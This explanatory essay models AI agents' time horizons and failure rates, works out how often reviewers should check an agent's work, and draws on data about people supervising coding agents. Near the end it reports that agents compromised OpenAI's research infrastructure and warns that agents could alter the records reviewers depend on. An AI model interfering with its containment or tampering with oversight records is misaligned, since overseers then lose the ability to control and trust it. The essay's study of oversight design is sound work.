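An agent with an *H* of 8 hours would complete 50% of 8-hour tasks, 25% of 16-hour tasks and 3% of 40-hour tasks. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *T* = 0.32*H*, or about 2.6 hours. A company that needs 99% reliability could give this agent only tasks of about 7 minutes or less.

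Some early results fit the model well. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.36. For GPT-5, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the figures were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of only 0.18.

A more flexible formula, 2^(−(*T*/*H*)^*κ*), allows the failure rate to change during the task. The rate is constant if *κ* is 1 and falls if *κ* is lower. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites Hamilton's fits, in which *κ* is between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Those values imply 80% horizons of 0.15 to 0.28 times *H*. Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant rate and concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

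If that were true, a supervisor should watch the first hour most closely. But Zhao shows that we can't infer this from the curves. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half of the tasks are hard, with an *H* of 2 hours, and half are easy, with an *H* of 32. The agent's overall 50% horizon is then about 6 hours and its 80% horizon about 1.3, a ratio of 0.22. The failure rate seems to fall with length because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, and the successes on longer tasks come mainly from the easy ones.

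Repeated attempts at the same task provide a better test. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed four times in a row on a one-hour task as once on a four-hour task of the same difficulty. The task length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row should therefore be a quarter of its ordinary horizon, which is the length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding on a single attempt. In METR's data, it is shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4, according to work that Zhao cites, so attempts at the same task have the same outcome more often than they would if the failure rate were constant.

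Under certain assumptions, Zhao's own test on METR's older data rejected both constant and falling failure rates for the five leading models, which suggests that the rate rises during a task. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The test also can't distinguish between a rising failure rate and human time being a poor guide to a task's difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that human time is a poor guide for short tasks. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the AI systems.

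So the rule of 0.32*H* is probably too generous for recent models, and could be far too generous for ordinary work. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible and the constant-rate model holds for the rest. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent must complete 94% of the possible ones, which it can do only for tasks of up to about 0.09*H*.

### How often to check the work

The constant-rate model is still useful for showing what checkpoints do. Suppose an agent with an *H* of 8 hours takes on an 8-hour task, again in human time. If a reviewer checks only the finished work, half of the attempts fail, so the agent needs two attempts on average, or 16 hours of work.

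If the reviewer checks every 2 hours and sends back any part that contains an error, each part takes an average of 2/0.84 = 2.4 hours, because the agent gets it right with probability 2^(−2/8), or 84%. All four parts take about 9.5 hours. In general, a task of length *T* with a check every *c* hours takes *T* × 2^(*c*/*H*) hours on average.

| Time between checks | Agent's work, hours | Average number of reviews |
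|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 16.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 hours | 11.3 | 2.8 |
| 2 hours | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 1 hour | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 30 minutes | 8.4 | 16.7 |

Checking every 2 hours instead of only at the end saves 6.5 hours of the agent's work and requires about three more reviews. Going from hourly to half-hourly checks saves about 20 minutes and requires eight more reviews. Checkpoints save far more time on longer tasks. With the same agent, a 40-hour task would take 1,280 hours if the reviewer looked only at the end, and 48 hours with a check every 2 hours.

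These figures assume the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer misses 20% of the faulty parts, about 14% of the finished tasks will contain an error. The next table keeps the 2-hour checks and varies the share of faulty parts the reviewer misses. The last column adds a perfect test of the finished program, and the agent starts over if the program fails.

| Faulty parts missed | Agent's work, hours | Finished tasks with an error | Agent's work with a perfect final test, hours |
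|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 0% | 9.5 |
| 20% | 9.2 | 14% | 10.6 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 30% | 12.5 |
| All | 8.0 | 50% | 16.0 |

A careless reviewer makes the agent look more efficient because the agent redoes less work, so a company that counted only hours would reward careless reviewers. But even a reviewer who misses half of the faulty parts saves 3.5 hours if a good final test follows. Reviewers who catch every error but also send back 20% of the sound parts raise the total from 9.5 to 11.9 hours.

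The example also assumes that an agent's chance of success is the same after a failure, which is often untrue. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six attempts at a task would have had the same result only 3% of the time. When an agent fails a part twice, the reviewer should probably explain what is wrong or do that part, rather than ask for a third attempt.

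Some work has no natural stopping points. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems, so after 2 hours there may be nothing finished to check.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could let the agent act without asking. They could also interrupt it during a turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

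| Users | Sessions with every action approved automatically | Turns that users interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| New | about 20% | 5% |
| Experienced | over 40% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that experienced users catch more errors. They may also have attempted harder tasks, and people who found the agent unhelpful may have stopped using it before becoming experienced.

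On harder tasks, people interrupted Claude Code more often, and its requests for help rose even faster. It stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. But in other data from Anthropic's customers, people had some part in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds.

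People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), and only 11% of its stops were to get approval for an action. Claude classified the reasons in this study, so the percentages depend partly on its judgment.

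OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the previous six months, the company's researchers also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's success rates on long tasks are therefore partly the result of human help.

When people have to approve each action, they can stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem that planners at a busy retailer would recognise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". It would move people towards the bottom row of the second table. Anthropic has since replaced most of these approvals with an automated check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in the company's tests.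 The earlier figures on approvals therefore describe an arrangement that many users no longer have.

An automated check for dangerous commands doesn't replace interruptions that supply missing context, though. Deleting a test file may be safe but still wrong if the user needs it for a demonstration tomorrow.

### Where agents differ from forecasts

The planner's twelve forecasts are separate, so a mistake in the one for March does not change the one for April. But an agent that misreads the units in a sales database in its first hour may base the next seven hours of work on that mistake. Earlier mistakes also made later steps less accurate in experiments described in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, although a model that reasoned before answering stayed fairly steady over 100 turns. Both effects are reasons to correct an agent early, and they have no close equivalent in the planner's forecasts.

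*The Ineliminable Anchor* also notes that asking models to reconsider can lead them to replace correct answers with wrong ones, much as planners' small changes often made sales forecasts worse. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong should therefore let the agent continue.

Averaging the human's forecast with the model's is the most dependable remedy for poor overrides, but reviewers can rarely do the same with an agent's decisions. If the agent has built the program around one database and the reviewer prefers another, the reviewer has to accept the agent's choice or replace it. Replacing it requires better judgment than moving a forecast halfway toward the reviewer's own.

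The idea of an information advantage carries over well. Sales planners helped most when they had information the software lacked, and people most often interrupted Claude Code to give it information it lacked. But after several hours, the agent may have the advantage, because it has read thousands of lines of code that the reviewer has never seen. As in the off-switch game, waiting for a person is useful only if that person can tell good actions from bad ones. A reviewer who can't follow the code may still know what the program is for, and can check its results on a few real orders.

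Feedback on a long task is usually quick. Within days, a company can test most of the programs an agent writes, so it can measure the agent's reliability and its reviewers' error rates much sooner than it can judge overrides of long-range forecasts. The exception is work whose value emerges slowly, such as choosing a research direction. Such work depends on a long-range forecast, and feedback on it is slow too.

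A forecast has no effect until someone acts on it, whereas an agent acts as it works. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If these occurred at random, a task with 200 actions would have about an 80% chance of including at least one. In practice they cluster in certain kinds of work, which makes it easier to require approval for them. A person has to check an email like that before the agent sends it, wherever that falls in the schedule, because redoing the work afterwards won't recall it.

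Unlike sales forecasts, agents can also interfere with the systems meant to contain them. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions. A review every 2 hours offers little protection if the agent can alter the records the reviewer relies on, so those records have to be stored where the agent can't change them.

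Finding out whether an intervention helped is also harder with agents. When a planner changes a forecast from 110 to 119, the actual sales figure shows how far off both numbers were, but when a reviewer redirects an agent, nobody sees how the original plan would have turned out. More than half of OpenAI's successful long tasks included interventions, which may have rescued the work, or the agents might have succeeded anyway. A company could test this on a sample of tasks by letting a second copy of the agent finish without interruption in an isolated environment and comparing the two results.
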